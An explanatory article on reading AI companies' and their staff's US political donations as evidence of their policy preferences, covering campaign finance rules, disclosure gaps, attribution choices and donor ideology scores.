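# What AI Companies' Political Giving Reveals About Their Policy Preferences

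## Why look at the money, and what the law lets us see

AI companies take part in American politics in two ways that outsiders can follow. They publish positions on how governments should regulate AI, in blog posts, testimony and letters to legislators. They also put money into elections, as do their founders, executives, employees and investors. By June 2026, super PACs focused on AI (committees that may raise and spend without limit) had spent $43.3 million on that year's congressional races, according to a count by the nonprofit OpenSecrets cited in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*.

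Researchers compare AI companies' stated positions with their political giving to see whether the two match. For example, if a company says it supports safety rules for AI, they look at whether its money goes to people who would pass such rules or to people who would block them.

### Revealed preference

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed working out what consumers want by watching what they buy instead of asking them. If a shopper could afford either of two baskets of goods and took the first, the shopper prefers the first. Economists call this revealed preference. By the same reasoning, a donor who could have backed either of two candidates and paid to help one probably wanted that one to win.

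A company's political gifts can reveal more about its preferences than its public statements do. A company that privately dislikes regulation can issue a statement in favour of it as easily as a company that wants it, so a listener learns little from the statement alone. A large gift uses up money, and a public one can make enemies, so a donor who does not want the result has less reason to give. How much an observer can learn depends on the size of the gift relative to the donor's means, so a $3,500 cheque from a billionaire is weak evidence.

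Donors' preferences are harder to infer than shoppers', though. A candidate has positions on taxes, China, immigration and much else, so a donation may have had nothing to do with AI. Both candidates in a race may hold the same view of AI, or none. We also see only the donations that the law requires to be disclosed, whereas an observer of shoppers sees everything they buy. A company that gave publicly to popular causes and quietly to unpopular ones would therefore look better than it is.

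Individual gifts can easily mislead readers about a donor's policy views. In October 2024, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave $3,300 each, then the legal maximum, to Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn (Massoglia 2025, *Money in Politics Roundup*). When Congress considered a moratorium on state AI laws the next year, Cruz championed it and Blackburn sponsored the amendment that killed it. The two gifts therefore point to opposite conclusions about Altman's view of state regulation.

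### Two reasons to give

Political scientists usually start from two motives for giving. Ideological donors give to elect people who share their views, so they have reason to favour one side consistently, care about close races, and support like-minded challengers who hold no power yet. Those views need not concern AI, and a donor's party may be a poor guide to their views on AI. Massoglia lists the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale as supporters of the same AI industry super PAC network, though Conway supported Kamala Harris in 2024 and Lonsdale gave $1 million to a group that backed Donald Trump.

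Access-seeking giving is meant to win a hearing from whoever holds power. The donor has reason to favour incumbents, committee chairs and likely winners in both parties, and need not agree with any of them. The clearest examples are gifts made after an election. Amazon, Google, Meta and Nvidia each gave $1 million to Trump's 2025 inaugural fund, and Microsoft gave $750,000, according to Massoglia. Since those gifts could not have changed who won, the obvious motive is goodwill, though a donor might also fear being the only company that didn't give.

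Very large outside spending can also be aimed at politicians outside the race. Molly White, an independent researcher quoted by Michigan Public, thinks a major aim of the AI super PACs is to send a message to other candidates who might take a side on regulation. In this view, one junior member of Congress hardly matters, and the winning side will use its victories as a threat. The donor still wants a policy, but we may learn more from the race about which politicians the donor hopes to frighten than about which candidate it wants in office.

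### Who may give, and how much

Under rules administered by the Federal Election Commission (FEC), a corporation may not give its own money to a candidate for Congress or the presidency. According to the FEC's *Who can and can't contribute*, the ban also covers incorporated nonprofits and trade associations. Partnerships, which include some investment firms, may give within limits, and each gift also counts against the partners' personal limits.

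A company may instead set up a corporate PAC, which the law calls a separate segregated fund. The company can pay the fund's running costs, but the money for political gifts must come from individuals. Under the statute published on GovInfo, a company may solicit only its stockholders, its executive and administrative staff, and their families. Anyone who solicits an employee must explain the fund's political purpose and the employee's right to refuse without reprisal. The company also may not reimburse donors through bonuses or other compensation, according to the FEC's *Who can and can't contribute to the SSF*. The company therefore doesn't fund the gifts its PAC makes in its name, which makes them an unusual kind of costly signal.

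Individuals, from a junior engineer to a founder, may give to as many candidates as they like. The FEC's *Contribution limits* lists the 2025–26 cap as $3,500 per candidate per election. A primary and a general election count separately, so the usual maximum is $7,000 per candidate.

Super PACs, by contrast, may take unlimited sums from individuals, companies and unions, provided they give nothing to candidates and do not coordinate their advertising with them, as the FEC's *Registering as a Super PAC* explains. They mostly make independent expenditures, which support or oppose a named candidate without any campaign's involvement. Companies may also fund 501(c)(4) groups, nonprofits that can do some political work alongside other activities.

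A company can give far more to outside groups than its PAC can give to candidates. A corporate PAC that gave the maximum, $10,000 across a primary and a general election, to one candidate in each of the 435 House districts would spend $4.35 million. In February 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, announced a single gift of $20 million to a 501(c)(4) group.

| Channel | Who pays | Cap, 2025–26 | What the public can see | When |
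|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual gift to a candidate | Citizens and permanent residents, including executives and staff | $3,500 per election | Name, employer and amount, once a donor passes $200 | Quarterly and around elections; late gifts of $1,000 or more within 48 hours |
| Corporate PAC gift to a candidate | Mainly managers and stockholders, who may each give the PAC $5,000 a year | $5,000 per election for an established PAC; $3,500 for one that does not yet qualify as "multicandidate" | Every gift to a candidate; the PAC's own donors above $200 | Monthly or quarterly in an election year |
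| Gift to a national party committee | Individuals and PACs | $44,300 a year from an individual; $15,000 from an established PAC; more for special accounts | Donor and amount | Monthly |
| Gift to a super PAC | Individuals, companies, unions and nonprofits, but not federal contractors | None | Donors above $200, with amounts | Monthly or quarterly in an election year; monthly or twice a year otherwise |
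| Super PAC advertising for or against a candidate | The super PAC | None | Amount, date, candidate, and whether for or against | Within 48 hours at $10,000; within 24 hours at $1,000 near an election |
| Gift to a 501(c)(4) group | Anyone, including companies; contractors may not give for political purposes | None | Usually no names; some donors above $200 if the group buys election advertising | Quarterly for those donors; the public copy of the annual tax return omits names |

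On 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the limits on what parties may spend in coordination with their candidates, as the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026) reports. The caps on contributions from individuals and corporate PACs did not change, according to Covington's *Supreme Court Decision in National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026). But a party can now use a donor's $44,300 to support a candidate much more directly, and the donor's entry in the records will still show only the party.

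The ban on political contributions by federal contractors deserves more attention than it gets, because several AI developers sell to the government. The FEC's *Federal government contractors* (2024) says a contractor may not give to any party, committee or federal candidate, super PACs included, or to anyone else for a political purpose. The ban starts when contract negotiations open or the agency sends out its request for proposals, whichever comes first. It does not cover state and local elections, and the contractor's officers, employees and stockholders may still spend their own money. So a company may be missing from a super PAC's donor list because of the law, not by choice. In that case, its founders' personal gifts are the natural place to look.

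### What stays hidden

The public learns about political ad spending sooner than it learns who paid for it. Nonprofits and other outside spenders must report within 48 hours once they have spent $10,000 on a race, according to the FEC's *48-hour reports for independent expenditure filers*. In the last 20 days before an election, the threshold falls to $1,000 and the deadline to 24 hours, according to the FEC's *24-hour reports for independent expenditure filers*. Super PACs face the same deadlines. These reports cover spending, but a super PAC's donors appear only in its regular filings. If it raises its money after the last filing before a primary, voters may not learn the donors' names until after they vote.

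Nonprofits are the bigger gap in disclosure. According to the Congressional Research Service's *501(c)(4)s and Campaign Activity*, a 501(c)(4) group reports its large donors to the tax authorities, but the public does not get the names. A group that buys advertising for or against a federal candidate must make some disclosures. Under an older regulation, it had to name only donors who gave to further the specific expenditure it was reporting. A federal court threw out that regulation in 2018, and the FEC (2018) then told such groups to name everyone who had given more than $200 in the year for political purposes. Donors who give for general support or public education can still go unnamed.

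The group can also give money to a super PAC instead of running ads itself. The super PAC then lists the nonprofit as its donor, and the original source isn't disclosed. The Congressional Research Service's *Donor Disclosure* describes this as one option for groups that want to avoid the reporting rule. Washington Examiner's *New dark money network could exploit campaign finance loophole banning federal contractors* warned that contractors could use the same route. Craig Holman of the watchdog group Public Citizen told the paper that earmarking a gift for the super PAC would still break the law, but that the FEC tends to ignore such violations. Even a contractor that donates openly may face only a small fine. The commission fined the Hamilton Company $56,000 over a $300,000 super PAC donation.

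For most of the 2026 campaign, the FEC could not fine anyone. *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the commission had only two of the four commissioners it needs to act on enforcement and had not been able to hold a meeting for over a year and a half. More than 300 cases had piled up, nearly a third of them close to the five-year limit for bringing them. Two nominees cleared a Senate committee on 1 December, and *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months*, a 7 December statement by the reform group Issue One, looked ahead to their confirmation. Committees had to keep filing throughout, and their filings are the best evidence available, but for 19 months the people filing them knew that the commission could not penalise a false or missing entry. The Justice Department could still prosecute deliberate violations.

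### What the money is about

The main policy dispute is over who should write the rules for AI developers. Congress has not passed a general AI safety law, but three states have passed their own laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours (for both laws, see The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 imposes similar duties and, from 2028, requires large developers to undergo annual independent audits. Illinois is the first state to require such audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July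 2026).

Preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, would put some or all of this at risk. Its supporters in the industry argue that fifty different sets of state rules would slow development and give China an edge, according to The Next Web's *AI companies are spending hundreds of millions on the midterms* (2026). Opponents object to removing state protections before a federal replacement exists. A 2025 budget bill included a five-year freeze on state AI laws. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, and a second attempt later that year, urged by President Trump, also failed, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Again Drops Bid to Block State AI Laws*.

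The administration then tried to override state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order creating a task force to challenge those laws in court. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal rules would displace conflicting state rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes these moves and notes that none is a statute.

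The current proposals in Congress come from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their June draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their FRONTIER Act would bar new obligations on developers for risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, which are the subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. Broadband Breakfast reports that in November, with Democrats about to take over the House, Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would override only state laws weaker than the federal standard.

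That distinction matters when checking a company's words against its money. A company can truthfully say "We support a national standard" whether it wants a federal minimum with tougher state laws on top or a weak federal law and no state laws at all.

Two rival networks have organised much of the election money around this dispute. Leading the Future, a super PAC network, favours light regulation and a single national standard. It gets most of its funds from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. The Public First network, made up of the nonprofit Public First Action and its allied super PACs, backs candidates who want AI safeguards. Part of its money comes from Anthropic and its staff.

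## Deciding whose money counts as the company's

Federal election records list political money in separate entries, filed by the committees that received or spent it, so anyone who wants a total for OpenAI or Anthropic has to add it up. Most of this work is clerical, but deciding whether a gift from a founder, an engineer or an investor counts as the company's takes judgment. Depending on that decision, OpenAI's giving in the 2026 election cycle is either zero or about $50 million.

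### Building the record

Committees attach itemised lists, called schedules, to the reports they file with the FEC. Schedule A lists receipts, with each donor's name, employer and amount. Schedule B lists payments, including gifts to candidates and transfers to other committees. Schedule E lists independent expenditures and the candidate each one supported or opposed. The *AI Policy FEC Tracker* from Transformer, a publication covering the politics of AI, collects all three schedules from the FEC every six hours.

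Gifts to candidates appear in the candidates' receipts, so a researcher who wants to know what Anthropic's staff gave has to search those receipts for donors who named Anthropic as their employer. Spellings vary, and Transformer groups the common variants under one label. Some entries also name the wrong employer. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* mentions a donor with $17,500 in gifts listed under OpenAI who had left for Anthropic in 2024. OpenAI staff had given a little over $300,000 by the end of March 2026, so this one donor accounted for nearly 6% of the company's figure. Big employers are even harder to classify, because a donor who writes "Google" may train models at Google DeepMind or sell advertising.

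Many gifts reach a campaign through a conduit, such as ActBlue for Democrats or WinRed for Republicans, which collects money online and passes it on as the donor directs. Both the conduit and the campaign report the gift, so a researcher has to trace it to the campaign and drop the conduit's entry. Otherwise the same money is counted twice, and half of the total seems to have gone to the conduit.

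Transfers between allied committees cause larger errors. In the second quarter of 2026, Leading the Future sent $10 million each to two affiliated super PACs, Think Big and American Mission, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Leading the Future had already reported its donors' gifts as receipts, and the two affiliates then reported the transfers as receipts too. Adding up all three committees' receipts would therefore overstate what donors gave by $20 million. Analysts can avoid this by counting each dollar only once, either when it enters the network to determine who gave it or when it leaves to determine what it paid for.

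The same double counting can happen on a small scale with AnthroPAC, a PAC that Anthropic's staff fund. Transformer reports that the PAC had raised $403,937 by mid-October and given $198,250 to candidates by 1 December. Adding the two figures counts the donations to candidates twice and gives $602,187 of "Anthropic" money, about 50% more than the PAC had raised.

Committees also correct their reports by filing amended versions that repeat the unchanged entries, so researchers have to drop the old version to avoid counting those entries twice. Ad spending can also be counted twice, because a super PAC reports a large independent expenditure within a day or two and then lists it again in its next regular report.

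Even a clean federal record leaves out gifts to state campaigns. Beale (2026), in *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns*, found such gifts in Massachusetts, where lawmakers were weighing new AI safety rules. Shultz (2026), in *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes*, searched state databases and found that Brown had given $5,300 to Marsha Blackburn's campaign for governor of Tennessee. A search of FEC data would miss this gift, which is relevant to anyone studying Anthropic's politics because Blackburn helped defeat the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws.

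### Four attribution rules

The narrowest rule counts only money from the company's own treasury and gifts from its corporate PAC. Someone with authority at the company chose to make these gifts, so they come closest to a revealed preference of the company itself. OpenAI has argued for this reading. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn’t Like the Attention Its Co-Founder’s Political Donations Are Getting* quotes a company statement saying that employees are free to donate and that when they do, "they speak for themselves and not OpenAI". However, because of the legal bans on company and contractor gifts, a company with strong political aims may have an empty record and look neutral under this rule while its founders do all the giving.

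A wider rule also counts gifts from top executives, who decide what the company lobbies for and many of whom own a good deal of it. Center for Political Accountability's *Corporate Political Activity Primer* (2026) notes that outsiders often see executives' personal gifts as reflecting the company. That perception could be mistaken, but *Do CEOs Affect Employees’ Political Choices?* (2019) offers better support for counting these gifts. It found that share returns were significantly higher when candidates backed by the chief executive won than when candidates backed by employees won. This suggests that a chief executive's gifts match shareholders' interests more closely than employees' gifts do.

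A partnership's political gifts also count as its partners' own, so a single payment can belong to both the company and a person. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave Leading the Future $12.5 million under their own names, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). When more money arrived in the spring, the advocacy group Tech Oversight Project (2026) wrote that the two men's gifts appeared to be a partner donation from their investment firm, Andreessen Horowitz.

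Including donations from all employees adds many more donors and makes the total less dependent on one rich person's preferences, at least if no employee is rich. Few employees have a say in company policy, but they have some leverage because AI developers compete for researchers, who can leave. Their donations are a fair guide to what the workforce wants, which may differ from what the company wants.

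The widest rule adds investors, who stand to gain or lose from regulation and sometimes sit on the board. But investors own stakes in many companies, so the same gift would count toward each company's total. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes Leading the Future as funded by OpenAI's president and its investors. Under this rule, a gift from a venture capital firm that invests in OpenAI would count once for the firm and again for OpenAI, and a table of company totals would add up to more than donors gave.

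A rule that counts individuals' donations as a company's must specify whether it uses the donor's employer at the time of the donation or the current one. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was vice president of research at OpenAI when he gave $5,000 to Joe Biden's 2020 campaign effort, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC*. Using his current employer would attribute that donation to Anthropic, which did not yet exist, instead of OpenAI.

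It is sensible to keep four figures for each company and never merge them, so that readers can see whether a large "company" total came from the treasury, the president or a shareholder.

### Do executives and staff give as the company does?

The choice of rule would hardly matter if executives and employees gave much as their companies did. Bonica (2016), in *Avenues of influence*, tested this for executives. He matched the 4,493 chief executives and directors of Fortune 500 companies serving in July 2012 to a database of campaign gifts and found that 83% had given. He then compared an ideological model of their giving with an "investor" model, which corresponds to access-seeking.

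For each donor with at least 25 federal gifts between 2004 and 2012, Bonica tested which model fitted better:

| Donors | Ideological model fits better | Investor model fits better | No clear winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives and directors | 397 | 27 | 366 |
| Corporate PACs | 111 | 680 | 402 |

The two groups also reacted differently when power changed hands. Corporate PACs gave 65% of their money to the Republican majority in 2005–06, then split it about evenly between the parties once Democrats had taken both chambers. The Republican share of executives' and directors' giving instead rose from 48% in 2005–06 to 61% in 2008 and 91% in 2010, as some of them wrote large cheques to outside groups trying to win Congress back. Corporate PAC donations therefore mostly reflect whom the company needs to talk to, while executives' donations mostly reflect their own politics.

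Bonica also found that most large companies had both liberal and conservative donors on their boards. When he added up the directors' gifts by company, the totals began to look like a corporate PAC's, balanced between the parties, although most directors gave to only one. Pooling executives' gifts can therefore make a company appear to have a bipartisan strategy when no one there is following one.

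These results may not apply fully to AI developers. The data end in 2012, and mixed leadership teams are probably less common now. *The Political Polarization of Corporate America* (Fos, Kempf and Tsoutsoura, 2022) found from voter registrations that top executives increasingly segregated by party between 2008 and 2022. Bonica's companies were also large and mostly public, with many people to satisfy. He observed that the three corporations that spent most on independent expenditures in 2012 were all private, each controlled by one major Republican donor. Where one person runs a company, the difference between personal and corporate preferences may be small. This could be true of an AI company with a dominant founder, though it would take evidence to show that the founder is dominant.

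*How the Workplace Affects Employee Political Contributions* (Stuckatz, 2021) linked staff and PAC donations at 12,737 public companies from 2003 to 2018. Candidates supported by the employer's PAC received 16.7% of employees' donations, which suggests some workplace influence, but most of the giving went elsewhere. An earlier paper, *Political alignment between firms and employees in the United States* (Stuckatz, 2020), found that employee and employer contributions were highly correlated in data on 874 corporate PACs. The findings are compatible, since staff can lean towards the same party as their company's PAC while mostly choosing other candidates.

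Employees may give to the same candidates as their CEO without following the CEO's lead, since people may pick employers whose politics suit them, and a company and its staff often share a local member of Congress. Changes of CEO provide a better test. In *Do CEOs Affect Employees' Political Choices?*, employees gave three times as much to candidates the CEO supported as to other candidates, and the relationship held around changes of CEO, including those due to retirement or death. Politics is unlikely to have caused the retirements and deaths, so the pattern suggests that CEOs influence some of their employees' giving. Employees whose giving clashed with the CEO's were also more likely to leave. To the extent that employees copy the CEO, their gifts add little independent evidence about what the company wants.

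Some OpenAI employees gave to the side opposing the one their president funded. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that two of them gave a combined $205,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a committee supporting Alex Bores, a New York legislator and congressional candidate who had written an AI regulation bill. Think Big, the Leading the Future affiliate, was spending millions to defeat him. A third OpenAI employee gave $200,000 to Dream NYC, another pro-regulation group. A single total for "OpenAI staff" would therefore add together money given to opposing sides.

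### Two trackers and two totals for OpenAI

Two public trackers cover this money using different rules. Tech Influence Watch, run by the independent researcher Molly White, credits a company with gifts from the corporation itself and from anyone who lists it as an employer. White adds companies by hand as they appear in the data or in news reports. Transformer's tracker also matches donors by employer name, but it follows the employees of major AI companies and a chosen set of PACs with ties to the AI industry.

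By July 2026, Tech Influence Watch had counted $199 million from 18 AI companies. Andreessen Horowitz accounted for 47%, OpenAI for 25% and Anthropic for 10%. OpenAI says it gave nothing. Mission Local reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave about $50 million to Leading the Future and to MAGA Inc., a super PAC supporting Trump. Their gifts could account for nearly all of the 25% attributed to OpenAI, which also comes to about $50 million.

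Transformer puts OpenAI employees' giving at $12.6 million, about a quarter as much. One $12.5 million gift from Brockman to Leading the Future makes up over 99% of it. Transformer's page doesn't list MAGA Inc. as a recipient. Identifying donors by their listed employer would also miss his wife's gifts unless she had named OpenAI.

| | Tech Influence Watch | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Whose gifts count | The company's own, and those of anyone naming it as employer | Employees', matched by employer name |
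| Which recipients | Federal candidates, parties and committees of all kinds | Federal candidates and selected AI-linked PACs |
| How errors are fixed | White corrects misspellings, garbled employers and duplicates by hand | Software replaces amended filings and follows gifts through conduits |
| Ordinary employees | Counted, with identifying details removed | Named, as in the FEC filings |
| OpenAI total | About $50 million | $12.6 million |

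Without Brockman's gift, only $103,550 of Transformer's OpenAI total remains, and the political direction reverses. Of the 38 remaining gifts, 37 went to Bores or to Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 53. A reader would conclude from the total that OpenAI's people want light regulation, and would conclude the opposite from the number of donors. Both conclusions fit the data, so a company's figure should always come with its largest donor's share.

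Writers also sometimes name the employer when an employee gave the money. In the post that launched her tracker, White described Think Big as "backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI". OpenAI's president gave the money attributed to OpenAI, but readers could easily think the company gave it.

A second problem with a total for "AI company giving" is that much of the money had little to do with AI. By November, Tech Influence Watch had traced more than $207 million from the AI industry to 851 federal recipients. It lists $42 million of that under Donald Trump and $23.8 million under Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super PAC, which together make up nearly a third of the total. This is unsurprising because Andreessen Horowitz invests heavily in cryptocurrency, but it makes the total a poor measure of spending on AI policy.

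The site's labels need checking too. It describes Jobs and Democracy PAC as a supporter of Democratic candidates who favour the AI industry, but that PAC belongs to the Public First network and spent millions supporting Bores, whom Leading the Future's affiliate was trying to defeat. It is also unclear how the site reached Anthropic's 10%, or about $20 million. Gifts from named Anthropic staff make up only a few million of that. The total is close to the company's own $20 million gift to Public First Action that February, but White says she doesn't track undisclosed money, which would normally include gifts to nonprofits.

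Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports a similar total, over $180 million. The watchdog group combines companies' gifts with those of individual executives and investors, and includes money for industry-affiliated super PACs and for groups that don't disclose their donors. Its total overlaps with White's but measures something different, so it doesn't confirm White's figure, even roughly.

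### The 99.8% claim

Counting investors' donations as the company's can be badly misleading. In one version of a claim about Anthropic, "Anthropic" donors gave $200 million, 99.8% of it to Democrats. That is about 200 times the total for employees alone, who gave about $998,000, 82% of it to Democrats.

An early version appeared in October 2025 in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic backers gave $174M to Democrats before firm’s federal AI vendor list*. "Backers" was a fair word for the people it covered. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder and an early Anthropic investor, gave $38 million to a super PAC supporting Kamala Harris in 2024. Reed Hastings, the Netflix co-founder, had given Democrats more than $20 million before he joined Anthropic's board in May 2025. Amodei's own gifts came to more than $214,000, or about 0.12% of the $174 million, and included money for Hillary Clinton,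 whose last campaign ended years before Anthropic was founded.

Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine* later put the total at more than $611 million, again with 99.8% going to Democrats, from a circle that included board members, investors and employees. It placed Moskovitz at the centre of that circle and linked $135 million of political money to him. That amount alone would be about two-thirds of the earlier $200 million total.

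By November 2026, the description no longer mentioned investors. The New York Post column *Anthropic’s historic IPO will flood billions to Dems* (Moynihan, 2026) cited Bull Moose Project as saying that 99.8% of donations from Anthropic's "board, founders and employees" had gone to Democrats. The percentage was the same, but readers would now take it to describe people who work at or run the company.

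Even if the 99.8% is accurate for the people Bull Moose Project counted, it isn't evidence of how Anthropic's staff vote or what they want. Employees' $998,000 is only half of one percent of the $200 million. If those employees had all given only to Republicans, the Democratic share of the $200 million would still have been above 99%.

The employee figure is much more accurate, but it is out of date. It probably dates from spring 2026, since it fits Transformer's count of more than $880,000 from Anthropic employees by the end of March. In July, new filings showed that Amodei had given $1 million to the Public First super PAC and that five other Anthropic employees had given it more than $2 million, according to the Washington Examiner. Those gifts would bring the employee total to roughly $4 million. They also make the share going to each party hard to calculate, because the Public First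 network supports candidates from both.

The 82% figure also needs revising. It implies that about $180,000 went to recipients other than Democrats, so the count cannot have included the $250,000 that Shultz found Tom Brown gave to the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC. Adding his gift would cut the Democratic share to 66%. The employee figure is not very stable either, since one donation can shift it by 16 points.

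Even an accurate figure for the share of donations going to each party would be a weak guide to what Anthropic's staff want from AI policy. Transformer's list of recipients shows about $780,000 going to seven Democratic candidates, well over half of it to Bores and Wiener, who both wrote AI safety bills. Some of these donors may have chosen the candidates for their AI policy rather than their party.

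### What no rule can recover

All four rules depend on somebody disclosing the gift. Anthropic (2026) announced in July that it had given Public First Action a total of $40 million, on condition that the nonprofit not use the money to influence elections. Outsiders know the amount because Anthropic published it, but a competitor that made a similar gift would not have had to disclose it. Comparisons therefore tend to make more open companies look more political. Announced gifts to nonprofits belong on a separate line, with a note that companies with no entry may also have given.

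Leading the Future's spending has a different disclosure gap. In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center filed an FEC complaint against the super PACs Think Big and American Mission, alleging that they had paid for nearly everything through shell companies (Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026)). Think Big reported paying 96.8% of its spending, over $6.4 million, to Lantern Production Consultants LLC, and American Mission reported paying 94.4%, over $4.1 million, to Summit Ridge Media Group LLC. These figures come from Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending*, which adds that both companies were formed on the same day, a few weeks before the super PACs began spending heavily. Both companies are registered in Delaware and give mail centres as their addresses, according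 to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026).

By late October, Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, according to an Intercept analysis summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The network did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment. The FEC had too few commissioners to act on the complaint.

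The shell companies conceal which firms made the advertisements and sent the messages. Leading the Future's donors still appear among its receipts, and the super PACs still have to report which candidates they spent money on. The Campaign Legal Center argues that the law requires committees to disclose such subcontractors, and suggests that some subcontractors may have wanted to avoid publicity, or trouble with politicians who expect consultants to work for only one party. Without the names, outside researchers can't check whether the same consultants also work for an AI company, which would be useful evidence of how close that company is to the super PAC.

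## Estimating a donor's ideology from a list of gifts

FEC records show how much a donor gave and to whom, but not what the donor believes. The share given to each party is a crude measure of ideology, because a gift to a conservative Democrat counts the same as a gift to a socialist one. Political scientists therefore try to estimate each donor's ideal point, a number that places the donor on a scale from left to right.

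The best-known estimates are CFscores (campaign finance scores), which Bonica calculated from more than 100 million gifts (*Mapping the Ideological Marketplace*, 2014). Bonica assumed that donors tend to give to candidates whose views are near their own. If so, two candidates who share many donors probably hold similar views, and so do two donors who back the same candidates. With enough gifts, an analyst can place donors and candidates on one scale without using platforms or legislative voting records. This is useful for studying companies, because executives have no such voting records.

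State and federal politicians can be placed on the same scale because many donors give at both levels. In any given state, between 70% and 90% of the donors who fund state campaigns also give to federal ones, according to Bonica and Woodruff's *A Common-Space Measure of State Supreme Court Ideology* (2014). They also report a check in which donors who gave at both levels were scored twice, once from their state gifts and once from their federal gifts. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

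Bonica publishes the scores and the underlying gifts in the Database on Ideology, Money in Politics, and Elections, or DIME. When he announced it on the political science blog The Monkey Cage in 2013, it had scores for 51,572 candidates, 6,408 political committees, 13.7 million individual donors and 1.3 million organisations. According to Singer-Vine's *Political contributions, enhanced*, it has since grown to 500 million gifts made between 1979 and 2020.

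### How the calculation works

A donor's score is the average score of the candidates the donor gave to. A candidate's score is the average score of the candidate's donors. Both averages give every dollar the same weight:

- Donor's score = sum of (each gift × the recipient's score) ÷ total given
- Candidate's score = sum of (each gift × the donor's score) ÷ total received

Each formula uses the other's result, so the analyst starts with a rough guess and alternates between them. An average can't lie outside the range of the numbers averaged, so each round pulls the scores towards the middle, and after enough rounds everyone would have the same score. To prevent this, the analyst recentres the scores on zero after each round and rescales them to a fixed spread. The analyst stops when another round no longer changes the scores.

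Suppose that three donors give to four candidates. P and Q are Democrats, and R and S are Republicans.

| Donor | To P | To Q | To R | To S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $3,000 | $1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | $2,000 | $2,000 | 0 |
| Cleo | 0 | 0 | $1,000 | $3,000 |

The first guess puts both Democrats at −1 and both Republicans at +1. In round one, Ana scores −1 because all her recipients are at −1, Ben scores 0 because he gave equally to both parties, and Cleo scores +1. Each candidate's new score is the average of their donors' scores, weighted by dollars given. P stays at −1 because Ana is P's only donor. Q got $1,000 from Ana and $2,000 from Ben, so Q's score is (1 × −1 + 2 × 0) ÷ 3, or −0.33. The two Republicans, R and S, get the same pair of scores with positive signs.

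In round two, Ana's average changes to (3 × −1 + 1 × −0.33) ÷ 4 = −0.83 because Q has moved. That moves P to −0.83 and Q to −0.28. Multiplying every score by 1.2 puts the outermost candidates back at −1 and +1. This restores the round-one scores, so the calculation is finished.

| | First guess | Round one | Round two, before stretching | Round two, after stretching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | | −1 | −0.83 | −1 |
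| Ben | | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cleo | | +1 | +0.83 | +1 |
| P | −1 | −1 | −0.83 | −1 |
| Q | −1 | −0.33 | −0.28 | −0.33 |
| R | +1 | +0.33 | +0.28 | +0.33 |
| S | +1 | +1 | +0.83 | +1 |

Real data take more rounds of this loop. Bonica sorted gift amounts into $100 steps, then used correspondence analysis, a statistical technique that gives the same answer as the loop.

In the example, Q looks more moderate than P only because Ben gave to Q. Without Ben, Ana would be the sole donor to both candidates, and P and Q would have identical scores. If Ben is a lobbyist who gave to Q and R because they sit on a committee that matters to him, his gifts make them look more moderate because of his business interests rather than their views. Most real candidates have many more donors, which reduces this kind of error, but it won't average out if many donors give for the same reason.

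Large gifts can also dominate a donor's score. Someone who gives $1 million to a super PAC and $3,500 to each of 20 candidates gets over 93% of their score from the super PAC. The super PAC's own score comes from its donors, so if it has only a few, its score and theirs largely determine each other. Leading the Future would have this problem because a few donors dominate its funding.

### A model for PACs and a model trained on votes

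Before CFscores, Bonica had built a model that allows for other reasons to give. Bonica (2013), in *Ideology and Interests in the Political Marketplace*, applied it to PACs, which often have such reasons. In outline, the model works like this:

Tendency to give = donor's general generosity + candidate's general appeal + other measured reasons − (distance between their views)²

When a company's PAC gives to the chair of the committee that oversees its industry, the gift moves the PAC's CFscore towards the chair's. If the PAC model includes committee posts among its "other measured reasons", it can attribute the gift partly to the chair's job, and its estimate of the PAC's ideology moves less. However, the model can only account for measured reasons. If a company gives to a representative because he is drafting a preemption bill, and the data don't record who is drafting the bill, the model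 will still treat the gift as a sign of shared ideology. The model is also hard to run on a very large set of gifts, which is why Bonica used the simpler calculation for CFscores.

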